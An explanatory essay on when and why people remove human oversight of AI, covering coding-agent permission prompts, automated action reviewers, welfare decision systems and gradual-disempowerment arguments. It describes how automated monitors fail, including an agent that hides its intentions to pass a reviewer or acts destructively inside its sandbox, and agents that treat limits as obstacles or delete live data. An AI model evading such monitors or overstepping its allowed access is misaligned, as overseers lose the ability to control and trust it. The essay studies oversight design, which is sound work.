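# Why decision-makers remove human oversight of AI systems, and what follows

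## What human oversight is and who can remove it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is any arrangement that lets a person approve, watch, correct or stop what an AI system does. A radiologist exercises it when checking a program's reading of a scan, and a welfare caseworker when deciding whether to follow a program's finding on a claim. Laws require oversight for some uses of AI, and developers recommend it for many others. People set up these arrangements and can usually remove them. Researchers in several fields now study when people remove oversight and argue about whether they are right to do it.

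### A coding agent and its user

Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, is an AI agent, meaning a system that uses tools and takes actions to carry out a task in many steps, rather than only giving answers. When a developer asks it to fix a fault, it reads the files, edits the code and runs commands on the developer's computer. Most of these commands are harmless, but a few delete data or send it somewhere it should not go, and nobody can undo that afterwards. For this reason, the tool's standard setting used to be cautious. In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the user had to approve every change to a file and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). The agent displayed a permission prompt, and the command ran only if the developer clicked yes.

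This example involves three roles. The principal is the person or organisation that wants the task done and decides how much of it to delegate. The agent does the work. The human checker approves the work, watches it or stops it. Here the developer is both principal and checker. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as the typical position of someone who uses an agent, who has to pursue a goal and also judge whether each step towards it is safe. The developer is the one who is interrupted and the one who benefits when a mistake is caught in time, at least if the mistake would have harmed nobody else.

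In a public office, the principal, the checker and the person affected by the decision are different parties. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies a Dutch municipality that uses a program named Avola to assess claims for welfare benefits. Avola applies the written law on eligibility as a set of coded rules and is not a learning system. An outside contractor built it, a product owner on the municipal staff commissions and manages it, and caseworkers use it while keeping discretion over the final decision. The municipality is the principal and the caseworker is the checker, as when a ministry issues a system to its officials, but the applicant is the one who goes without money if the answer is wrong.

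Who can remove human oversight depends largely on their role. A Claude Code user can do it with a keypress in the middle of a session, by switching between several settings described in the tool's documentation (Anthropic, *permission modes*). An administrator can fix the starting setting for a whole organisation or forbid the automated one. The vendor sets the default that applies when neither of them chooses. In August 2026, Anthropic changed that default so that new sessions on its individual and team plans start in "auto mode", where a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users who had set a different default kept it, but everyone else now has to ask for the permission prompts they used to get automatically.

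Only the municipality can remove the caseworker's say in decisions, and only where the law allows it. But the caseworker can stop using that say by accepting whatever the program proposes, and the municipality may not notice for a long time.

### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. A human in the loop must approve each decision or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe the difference in causal terms, with the person in the loop as a gate and the person on the loop as a switch. They illustrate it with an older scale of automation levels. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives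 the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Baum and Laux regard this as a change of kind, though on the scale it is one more increment of machine authority. If the person has fallen asleep, a level-five system does not act, while a level-six system carries out its suggestion when the time to veto runs out.

A human over the loop sets the system's aims and limits beforehand and reviews its overall results afterwards, without following individual actions. Baum and Laux treat these two tasks as distant forms of being on the loop, "anticipatory" and "asynchronous". They note, however, that neither can change an individual decision as it is made, which is a good reason to give the role a separate name. The nearest official term is probably "human-in-command", which a 2019 European Union document cited in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses for an arrangement in which people remain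 the ultimate authority over a system.

One person can hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lanes and on the loop for routes, but can only adjust the braking sensitivity in advance. The same is true of coding agents. Nuro, a robotics company and one of the customers that Anthropic describes, runs agents overnight and has finished code changes ready for review by morning. No engineer approves the agents' commands during the night, but an engineer who must accept a change before it enters the product is still in the loop for that decision. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023),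 in *Humans in the Loop*, give the example of lifts, which no longer have operators but still go to the floor the passengers choose.

Larger organisations often divide these positions among several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. Removing the radiologist's check would leave the other two in place, but neither would catch an error in a single patient's report.

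Researchers define human involvement in AI decisions differently, and the difference matters for the rest of the subject. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision as a human in the loop, however useless the involvement, because lawmakers so often put people in positions where they can achieve nothing. Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for someone prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene. They would say that a person who clicks "approve" without judgement is in the loop but is not an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes the same view. The broader usage counts an approval requirement as oversight whether or not it works. One practical advantage of this usage is that it leaves a check's effectiveness to be measured, whereas the narrower usage makes effectiveness part of the definition.

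### Four ways in which oversight goes

"Taking the human out of the loop" suggests a single act. In practice a check can disappear in at least four ways:

- The principal abolishes it. Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system accuse people of fraud and begin to seize their wages and tax refunds, a case that Crootof and colleagues recount, with no human involvement at all.
- The principal confines it to fewer cases. One Claude Code setting lets the agent edit, move and delete files inside the project folder unasked, but keeps the prompt for most other commands.
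- The checker keeps it in form and no longer exercises it. A developer, tired of prompts, clicks "yes" without reading.
- The principal hands it to another machine. In auto mode a second model blocks the commands that it classes as dangerous.

The third, letting checks lapse, is the hardest to see from outside. Abolishing oversight, confining it or handing it over leaves a trace in a settings file or a procedure manual, but a lapsed check produces the same records as a diligent one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, and the company reports that users accept 97 per cent of prompts. That figure alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention, since most of the commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too.

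The four also overlap. A user tired of permission prompts has a reason to switch them off, and Claude Code makes this easy. Where auto mode is available, the prompt for a shell command can include an option that both approves the command and moves the session to auto mode. A handover also doesn't have to be complete. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user.

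Some organisations plan the removal in stages. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the present default, and many expected a move to on-the-loop supervision. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, wanted humans in the loop at the start and thought that "we can incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. Such a plan first confines oversight and eventually abolishes it, or nearly abolishes it. By contrast, a participant from defence surveillance works under a national law that requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, however capable the technology becomes.

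A principal that removes human oversight may later have to restore it. After a class action, for example, Michigan committed to involving a human in every fraud determination.

### What the human is there to do

Whether the loss of a check matters depends on what the check was for, and the people who impose one seldom spell that out. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a human in the loop may play. The roles fare very differently once the person approves everything:

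| Role | What the person is there to do | If the person approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, judge unusual cases, offset bias | Fails |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it breaks down | Fails unless the person still notices the breakdown |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Reasons come only after the fact |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person | Disputed |
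| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Survives, at least on paper |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | Survives |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Survives in part |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in a job | Survives |
| Interface | Help people to deal with the system | Survives |

Most people think of oversight as corrective, and this role covers more than catching plain mistakes. A program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, which is reasonable for nearly every patient but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A doctor who knows the patient can see that the program has applied a general rule to a case it does not fit, even though the program has not malfunctioned.

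The dispute over dignity is about what a hearing requires. On the strong view, which Crootof and colleagues find less palatable, a decision becomes more humane simply because a human took part. On the weaker view, human involvement matters because it gives the affected person a chance to explain unusual circumstances or contest the result. An official who signs without reading may satisfy the strong view but not the weaker one.

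A person can still be held accountable for an AI system after every other element of oversight is gone. US safety investigators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. No driver can correct anything in that time, but the driver was formally in charge when the car hit. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for harm they had no power to prevent. Gaube and colleagues regard such arrangements as the most serious failure of badly designed oversight because they create an illusion of control.

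A human check may also serve its purpose by making the system worse at something else. A regulator who required human approval of each high-frequency trade would want the delay, and would care little whether the human caught bad trades. Crootof and colleagues point out that keeping doctors in a process to protect their jobs could injure more patients if the doctors' interventions do more harm than good.

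Human oversight serves fewer purposes for a coding agent than in a benefits office. A coding agent's permission prompt exists mainly to catch dangerous commands, though it also adds some useful friction, and no applicant is waiting for a hearing. A caseworker may have to catch errors, recognise unusual claims, explain refusals and answer for them. If a second AI model caught more errors than a person, it would replace most of the prompt's function but only part of the caseworker's. Evidence from software development therefore applies to the corrective role of oversight in public administration, but has little bearing on the other roles.

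### What principals will do and what they should do

Throughout the debate, people discuss both whether principals will remove human checks as AI systems improve and whether they should, and they often answer one question when asked the other.

Whether decision-makers keep human oversight can depend on things other than whether it works. An agency may keep a worthless signature because the law requires it, or because it is convenient to have somebody to blame. A company may drop a check that works well because it pays the checker's wages and the harm falls on strangers. The number of errors human reviewers catch is direct evidence of whether oversight works, but it affects the decision to keep oversight only to the extent that decision-makers know the number and care about it.

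Anthropic's change of default is evidence on the first question because it shows a vendor replacing human approval for a large group of users at once. Anthropic's reasons for the change bear on the second question, but they are contested. Anthropic holds that tired users check poorly and that an automated check does the job better, although it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Mitchell and colleagues also start from fatigue, but they argue that developers should redesign agents, and employers should reorganise work, so that people can oversee the agents properly. A developer working alone on a private project can reasonably treat the choice of whether to keep human review as a matter of prudence, but a municipality deciding about benefits cannot, because the applicant who would be harmed by an error has no say in whether a human reviews the claim.

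## Will decision-makers take humans out of the loop?

Researchers disagree about whether other decision-makers will follow Anthropic in dropping routine human approval, and how far they will go. Some expect competition to push people out of decisions even where almost everyone would prefer to keep them involved. Others expect people to stay in charge because they dislike handing over control and because badly controlled AI is bad for business.

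### Why competition might remove people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small acts of delegation, without any AI system seizing power. It gives two reasons why these institutions serve people. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the institutions depend on people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more. A firm needs workers, and customers who earn wages. A government needs taxpayers, police officers and soldiers, and the police and soldiers might refuse an order. Nobody has seen a society without this dependence, so its effects are easy to overlook.

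AI weakens the dependence on people one function at a time. Once a system does a job better or more cheaply than a person, a firm that still has an employee review every decision pays for the employee and waits for the review. Kulveit and colleagues expect such firms to fall behind those willing to "cede substantial control to AI systems", and perhaps to become unable to compete. Training a human expert also takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must pay people minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, and few of these requirements have an equivalent for AI. A firm that expects to automate a job soon also has little reason to train anyone for it, so it has fewer capable people left when it decides whether to automate.

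Governments face a similar choice, but they compete with other states rather than other firms. As taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, governments also need their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income and can be less responsive to their populations. The comparison is the closest this part of the argument comes to historical evidence, although rentier states still rely on human officials and soldiers.

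*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory, and includes a short story about how a company might give up oversight. At first, staff check the AI's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save effort. Its instructions then become vaguer. Instead of describing each advertisement in detail, staff ask for a new campaign based on past successes, and give the system a bank account and the power to hire and fire to carry it out. Companies that refuse to work this way lose to those that accept it. Hendrycks calls the story speculative and far from certain.

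Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others, three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin. AI systems plausibly meet all three, since companies run different systems, build new ones from old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Selection could therefore shape AI systems even if nobody wants the result.

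Hendrycks supports the conditions with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how the average of a trait changes between generations. It can also describe firms. Let z be the share of its decisions that a firm leaves to AI without human approval, and let w be how widely the firm's way of working spreads, through its own growth or through imitation. If firms pass on their practices unchanged, the equation reduces to:

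change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ average w

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if firms with less human approval tend to spread faster, and negative if they tend to shrink. Selection alone therefore doesn't imply that oversight will disappear, because it would spread oversight if closely overseen firms did better.

The argument also depends on the claim that removing oversight benefits those who do it. Hendrycks supports this claim with the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its workings are much harder to follow. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not foreseen. At each stage, developers gave up some transparency in return for performance. This history is good evidence of what developers will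 give up when they build a system, but weaker evidence about whether a hospital or a bank will keep a person in charge of its decisions.

The steps of the combined argument have very different support:

| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| AI becomes cheaper or better than people at a function | Empirical for some functions, a forecast for nearly all of them |
| Organisations that keep people in the function lose ground | Assumed as a general rule, though testable in each industry |
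| Others copy the winners or go under | Empirical for ordinary products such as web browsers, assumed for oversight |
| Institutions that no longer need people's work, taxes or consent serve them less | Inferred from oil-funded states |
| People cannot win back the influence they have lost | Assumed, since no society has reached this stage |

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants in practice, extends the argument by adding an earlier stage. Before people compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with teams of a person and an AI assistant. If the person in such a team has come to rely on a distorted picture of reality, and the team still outperforms people who work without AI, work drifts away from what people value while a human formally remains in charge. This can happen without a principal abolishing any check.

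*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative account of government around 2049, focuses on how people lose the ability to judge for themselves. In its scenario, institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck delegate more to AI systems, so people get less practice, and eventually nobody is competent to contest the systems' decisions.

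### Why people might keep control

Many people do not want machines to decide for them. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes algorithm aversion as a preference for human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. In softer forms, people prefer the human without knowing which is more accurate. The paper traces the aversion to several causes. People want to make their own choices, as when a driver ignores the navigation app, and some find it distasteful for a machine to judge a person. They may believe that human experts know things an algorithm leaves out, or they may not understand why algorithms perform well. They also forgive a machine's error less readily than a person's.

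Sunstein and Gaffe conclude that public agencies might meet serious resistance if they rely on algorithms, for example in tax or bail decisions. They don't claim that the resistance will succeed, and they look for ways to overcome it, because rejecting a more accurate algorithm can do real harm. They also acknowledge that people sometimes favor algorithms, a tendency called algorithm appreciation. The effect of aversion also depends on who feels it. If benefit claimants dislike an automated decision but the agency's managers like it, the claimants' aversion protects the caseworker's role only if the claimants can influence the managers.

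Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely less on what people like than on how organisations adopt technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity, a transformative invention that took decades to change the economy. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing their steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after almost forty years, when owners had rearranged their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

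Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. They had earlier compiled about fifty uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, for example by estimating criminal risk. Most used statistical methods that were decades old. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic illustrates one reason for caution. It seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis.

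Narayanan and Kapoor also think that control makes commercial sense, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, became the leader in safety. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. In this industry, the covariance in the Price equation appears to have been negative. But the sample is only four companies, and the fourth, Tesla, had also been aggressive without clearly suffering for it so far. Crashes are also easy to see and to blame on the manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and competition from TikTok pushed rivals towards feeds that relied more heavily on algorithms.

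Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Kulveit and colleagues about human approval of every action. They call it an extreme form of oversight, in which the person usually becomes a rubber stamp or the product loses to a less safe competitor. The two groups disagree about what comes next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to supervise by other means: audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system at a set threshold, strict limits on what a system can access, and actions that a person can reverse. They predict that a growing share of human work will be this kind of control. Claude Code's auto mode is consistent with both groups' predictions, since it removes most human approvals but keeps other controls.

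In July 2026 Narayanan updated the argument in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His team at Princeton University had measured AI agents released over about two years and found that their accuracy rose dramatically while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70 per cent accuracy succeeds every time on 70 per cent of tasks, a company can give it those tasks. But the agent might instead fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, and then the company can hardly leave it unsupervised. Narayanan concluded that, for now, an agent can combine only two of three properties: being general-purpose, automated and usable where the stakes are high. Some companies that automated hastily had already faced costs and legal liability, for instance when an agent deleted live data.

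This explains why many principals keep people involved now, but it gives them less reason to do so as reliability improves, which Narayanan hopes it will. The part of the case that would still apply then is about institutions, and on this the keynote is more cautious than the 2025 essay. Narayanan says continued human control is "not guaranteed" and will take policy and politics. He warns that people who treat agents as black boxes will gradually give up control, and he limits his framework to a world without some future discontinuity, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves.

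### How each side answers the other

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, disputes the claim that adoption will be slow. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace and that cautious institutions matter much less. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Much of this happened without any hospital or law firm deciding on it. The figures undermine the idea that slow institutions can hold back their own staff, but they are weaker evidence that humans are losing control. When a doctor types in a treatment plan and asks the AI for warning signs, the doctor still decides, and the AI is an additional check on the doctor.

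Narayanan and Kapoor answer the argument from competition with the history of regulation. The clothing, meatpacking, steamboat and mining industries all went through races to the bottom on safety, because owners could leave workers or customers to bear the cost of accidents. The races ended once regulators made the owners pay. Kulveit and colleagues consider limits on AI mostly a stopgap. The more money a limit costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that accepts the cost may lose economic power to one that does not. They also doubt that one institution can safely fix another's problems. If a state redistributes AI profits to people who have lost their wages, those people depend on the state for income, but the state no longer depends on their taxes.

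According to Narayanan and Kapoor, countries have little reason to race in this way, since accidents mostly harm the country that allowed them. They point out that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. The comparison also shows the limit of their argument, which does not cover military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds the pressure severe in that case. A commander who keeps human operators when faster machines are available may look irresponsible. As an example of what could be lost, the paper cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of incoming missiles to be false even though the system he served favoured following protocol.

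Governments also have to enact civilian regulation before it can end a race. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues for making society more resilient to AI risks without extraordinary government powers, but acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

Another objection to the competition argument is that people will still own the AI systems. Shareholders today follow very few of their companies' decisions, yet the companies mostly serve them. If AI systems report honestly on what they do, owners and politicians will see when the results are bad and can change the systems or switch them off. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people become extremely powerful, which would be a serious harm but a different one from humanity as a whole losing control.

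Kulveit and colleagues doubt that seeing the problem would be enough. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on shaping laws and public opinion. An owner who finds that an agent has cheated customers can stop that agent, but when the harm comes from the way a whole industry competes, an owner who stops alone mainly helps rivals. People may also fail to notice the harm. Mitchell and colleagues point to conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users rated favourably even though the conversations left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. The objection is therefore most convincing for visible harms that fall on the owner, and least convincing for harms spread thinly over other people. Kulveit and colleagues describe the less visible harms in general terms and don't follow one industry from its first delegation to the point where its owners can no longer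 reverse it.

The two sides describe the same process in opposite ways. Narayanan and Kapoor find it reassuring that organisations require a system to do well on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. In Hendrycks's story, the company stops checking because the system has a good record. Both could be right about how organisations behave. A year without corrections is good evidence that a system can handle an ordinary year, but not that it can handle rare emergencies or the larger tasks that the organisation will give it next.

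### Where the predictions part

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers can investigate, including what people prefer. Experiments have found both aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them. The competition argument is supposed to hold whatever people want, so aversion alone would not refute it. Aversion would count against the argument if decision-makers themselves disliked automated decisions and kept human checks even when the checks cost them money.

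If people really do lose more trust in a machine than in a person after an error, a bad incident should bring human checks back. The AI Futures Project describes an apparent counterexample. In 2025 the chatbot Grok, built into a major social media site, produced hours of violent and extremist messages after an untested update. The company withdrew it briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. But asking a chatbot a question commits a user to very little, so the case is weak evidence about hospitals or banks. Better evidence would be whether organisations that restore a human check after an accident still have it a year later.

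The sides disagree most about outside pressure. Kulveit and colleagues expect the cost of keeping people involved to grow as AI improves, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability and regulation to make carelessness expensive. Either could be true in a given industry. Researchers could test this by looking at whether firms that keep human checks lose customers to similar firms that drop them.

Finally, principals can sometimes undo the removal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, so neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control is enough. The Michigan fraud case shows that an agency can reverse a removal while courts still have power over the agency. Reversal also takes people who know how to do the work. If firms stop training them, as Kulveit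 and colleagues expect, an organisation ordered by a court to restore human judgement might have nobody able to exercise it.

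## Should weak human checks be replaced or repaired?

Many human checks work badly. In one of Anthropic's experiments, for example, paid testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. Predicting how principals will respond to weak checks doesn't settle how they should respond. Companies that build agents mostly conclude that a second AI system should take over the routine checking. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers and employers have given the checkers a nearly impossible job and should fix it. Another argument, based on legitimacy, holds that some decisions belong to people even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

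### Why builders want to replace the check

A weak check can do harm of its own, because a company that believes somebody is reading every command has less reason to limit what the agent can reach. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, add that constant requests for approval drive people to drop their other protections. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can read files and edit certain folders. By default it must ask before it does anything outside the sandbox. Some users found this so tiresome that they gave Codex full access. Inside OpenAI, a sizeable minority had told it to allow any command beginning with "python", and a Python program can do almost anything on a computer. Others approved commands they didn't understand.

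OpenAI's remedy keeps the sandbox and its limits, and changes only who reviews requests to go beyond them, according to its *Auto-review* documentation. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. A separate AI reviewer examines the other 720, approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to carry on after four of the refusals, and stops to ask the user after the other three. A user who would have had 720 requests to review now has three, and can reasonably be expected to read them.

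Builders separate the reviewer from the working agent because training pushes the agent to finish its task, and it may treat a boundary as an obstacle. In auto mode, Anthropic also shows the reviewer the user's messages and the proposed commands but hides the agent's explanations, so that they cannot lead the reviewer to a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the reviewer did worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has also built a reviewer that judges each action in context.

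Builders combine this with limits that they or the principal set in advance. In auto mode, Anthropic intends the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside party, even at the user's request. A user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue on philosophical grounds for deciding more in advance. They imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every reply, she loses most of the benefit of delegating. If she only reviews general patterns later, she may discover too late that the agent has disclosed unpublished work. They propose that she write down the rules and values the agent must follow and when it must stop and ask her. She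 would then inspect what it did and revise the instructions. On their account, she must answer for the agent's conduct even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

This arrangement still depends on human attention. The research leader can leave something out of her instructions, and the agent can misread or disobey them. She can also stop inspecting the results, just as a developer stops reading permission prompts. Baum and colleagues therefore treat limits set in advance as an addition to live intervention, which happens when a stopping condition is met.

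Builders would keep human review for the decisions that people do examine. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, in which Claude Code shows its intended steps before it starts and the user can edit or reject them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The gap is good evidence that people read plans but weaker evidence that they notice danger, since users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. An agent may also depart from its plan, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do.

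The developers of these automated reviewers acknowledge their limits. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads every command carefully. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without intending to let it overwrite the change's history. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer sees only requests to leave the sandbox. An agent hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

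### Why the fault may lie in the design

The builders make their comparison with how people check now, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that people could check much better. Their August 2026 position paper draws on decades of research on automation but reports no experiments of its own, so its proposals are informed suggestions whose combined effect on people who oversee agents is unknown.

Mitchell and colleagues attribute weak human checks to agents that display their workings on their own terms and leave a person to make sense of them. The person usually sees the agent's recommendation before forming an opinion, which pulls the opinion towards it. Hundreds of routine approvals encourage quick, habitual thinking, and people don't easily switch to slow analysis when a dangerous command appears. Some vendors partly agree with this diagnosis. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns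 customers against sending every action to a human regardless of risk, and against showing reviewers a proposed action without the reasoning, data or possible consequences. If a reviewer misses a dangerous command under such conditions, that doesn't show that people are incapable of the work.

The supports that Mitchell and colleagues propose fall into six groups:

| Support | Example | Problem it addresses |
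|---|---|---|
| Friction | Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's | Drifting towards the machine's answer |
| Choice of decisions | The agent completes a unit of work and presents all the changes together | Fatigue, and judging steps out of context |
| Monitoring | The employer plants known errors and sees whether reviewers catch them | Checks that lapse unnoticed |
| Training | Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI | Loss of skill |
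| Scheduling | Reviewers take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks | Fatigue |
| Roles | Reviewers have relevant expertise and gain nothing from approving | Pressure to say yes |

Several of these would suit a benefits office. A caseworker could assess a claim before seeing the program's answer, and the municipality could occasionally insert a claim with a wrong answer. These planted errors measure the caseworker's attention directly, unlike an approval rate. Planted errors and compulsory breaks also work when reviewers are too tired to notice that their performance has dropped.

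The supports have drawbacks. Assessing every claim twice takes staff time, which the program was often meant to save. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to rate staff. Reviewers who know someone is timing them can leave a page open longer without reading it. Users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI, which gives vendors a commercial reason not to build them.

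Mitchell and colleagues propose that the reviewer be someone who does not benefit from approval, which rules out anyone checking an agent that works for them. This is very hard to apply to a developer working alone. A company could assign a colleague to review the riskiest commands, but a lone developer would probably have to rely on an automated check or strict limits.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak oversight could make agents worse. Developers often use people's reactions to improve their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training on those approvals rewards agents for producing more of it. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, with some support from research on chatbots that flatter their users. It could also affect automated reviewers. OpenAI judged the usability of its automated reviewer partly by how often it approved requests that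 users had approved, so a reviewer that copied careless users would score well. OpenAI sensibly measured safety separately, on constructed dangerous cases.

Some people object that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts and the user has to keep up. They accept that better explanations would help, but point out that an explanation can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. Others expect AI systems to become so well aligned with human wishes that oversight is unnecessary, and Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated this. These answers are reasonable, but none of them addresses the builders' main comparison, which is between automated and human reviewers. If an automated reviewer catches more dangerous commands than even a rested and trained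 person, most of the supports add little where the human's only job is to catch errors.

Anthropic's experiment cannot settle this, because it tested people at ordinary permission prompts, without breaks, grouped decisions or enough context. A fairer trial would give reviewers these supports, show them the same dangerous commands, and measure both what they caught and how long they took. It should also include people working with an automated reviewer, since the two may miss different things.

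The two camps' recommendations are more alike than their diagnoses suggest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits on what an agent may do unasked, and automated checks for properties that need no human judgement. But they want these checks to supplement human review, while the builders rely on automated checks first and keep human review as a fallback. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and doesn't require approving every action. Mitchell and colleagues could accept that, but would ask whether someone who has watched passively for an hour is in that position.

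### Decisions that people should make even at a cost

A better catch rate would not satisfy everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that caseworkers wrongly decide eight benefit claims in every hundred and a program wrongly decides five. Keeping the caseworkers then means three more wrong decisions in every hundred. People who defend human checks on grounds of legitimacy have to explain why this could be worth accepting. They usually answer that power over citizens should rest with people whom those citizens can question and, at least indirectly, remove from office, and that a program does not gain this standing by being more accurate.

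According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and that elected governments must shape the technology's future. The word "always" leaves no exception for AI systems that perform better than humans. Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact".

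Burnham's immediate concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, so the statement combines a claim about democracy with a warning about safety. It also requires less day-to-day involvement than "control" might suggest, because none of its four guardrails requires a person to approve each action. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, checks by independent experts and public benefit. A coding agent in auto mode could comply if its user can stop it and can follow what it is doing well enough to know when to stop it.

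Government control over AI does not guarantee any particular citizen a fair hearing. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that debates about oversight focus on the professional who uses the system, and asks whether the person subject to the decision has room "to understand, question, and reshape" it. A diligent caseworker whose decisions nobody can challenge fails this test. A human signature at the end of the process often fails it too, because the system may already have turned a person's need into a predicted cost, or merit into a score, leaving the official to choose among options the system has defined.

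If Ji is right, an agency may need people more for writing the rules and hearing appeals than for processing each claim. A municipality could let its program grant straightforward claims and send every proposed refusal to a caseworker with the time and authority to overturn it. This would preserve much of the program's speed while giving the people with the most to lose a review by a caseworker. But some claimants who receive too little money would never reach a caseworker, because their claims would count as granted.

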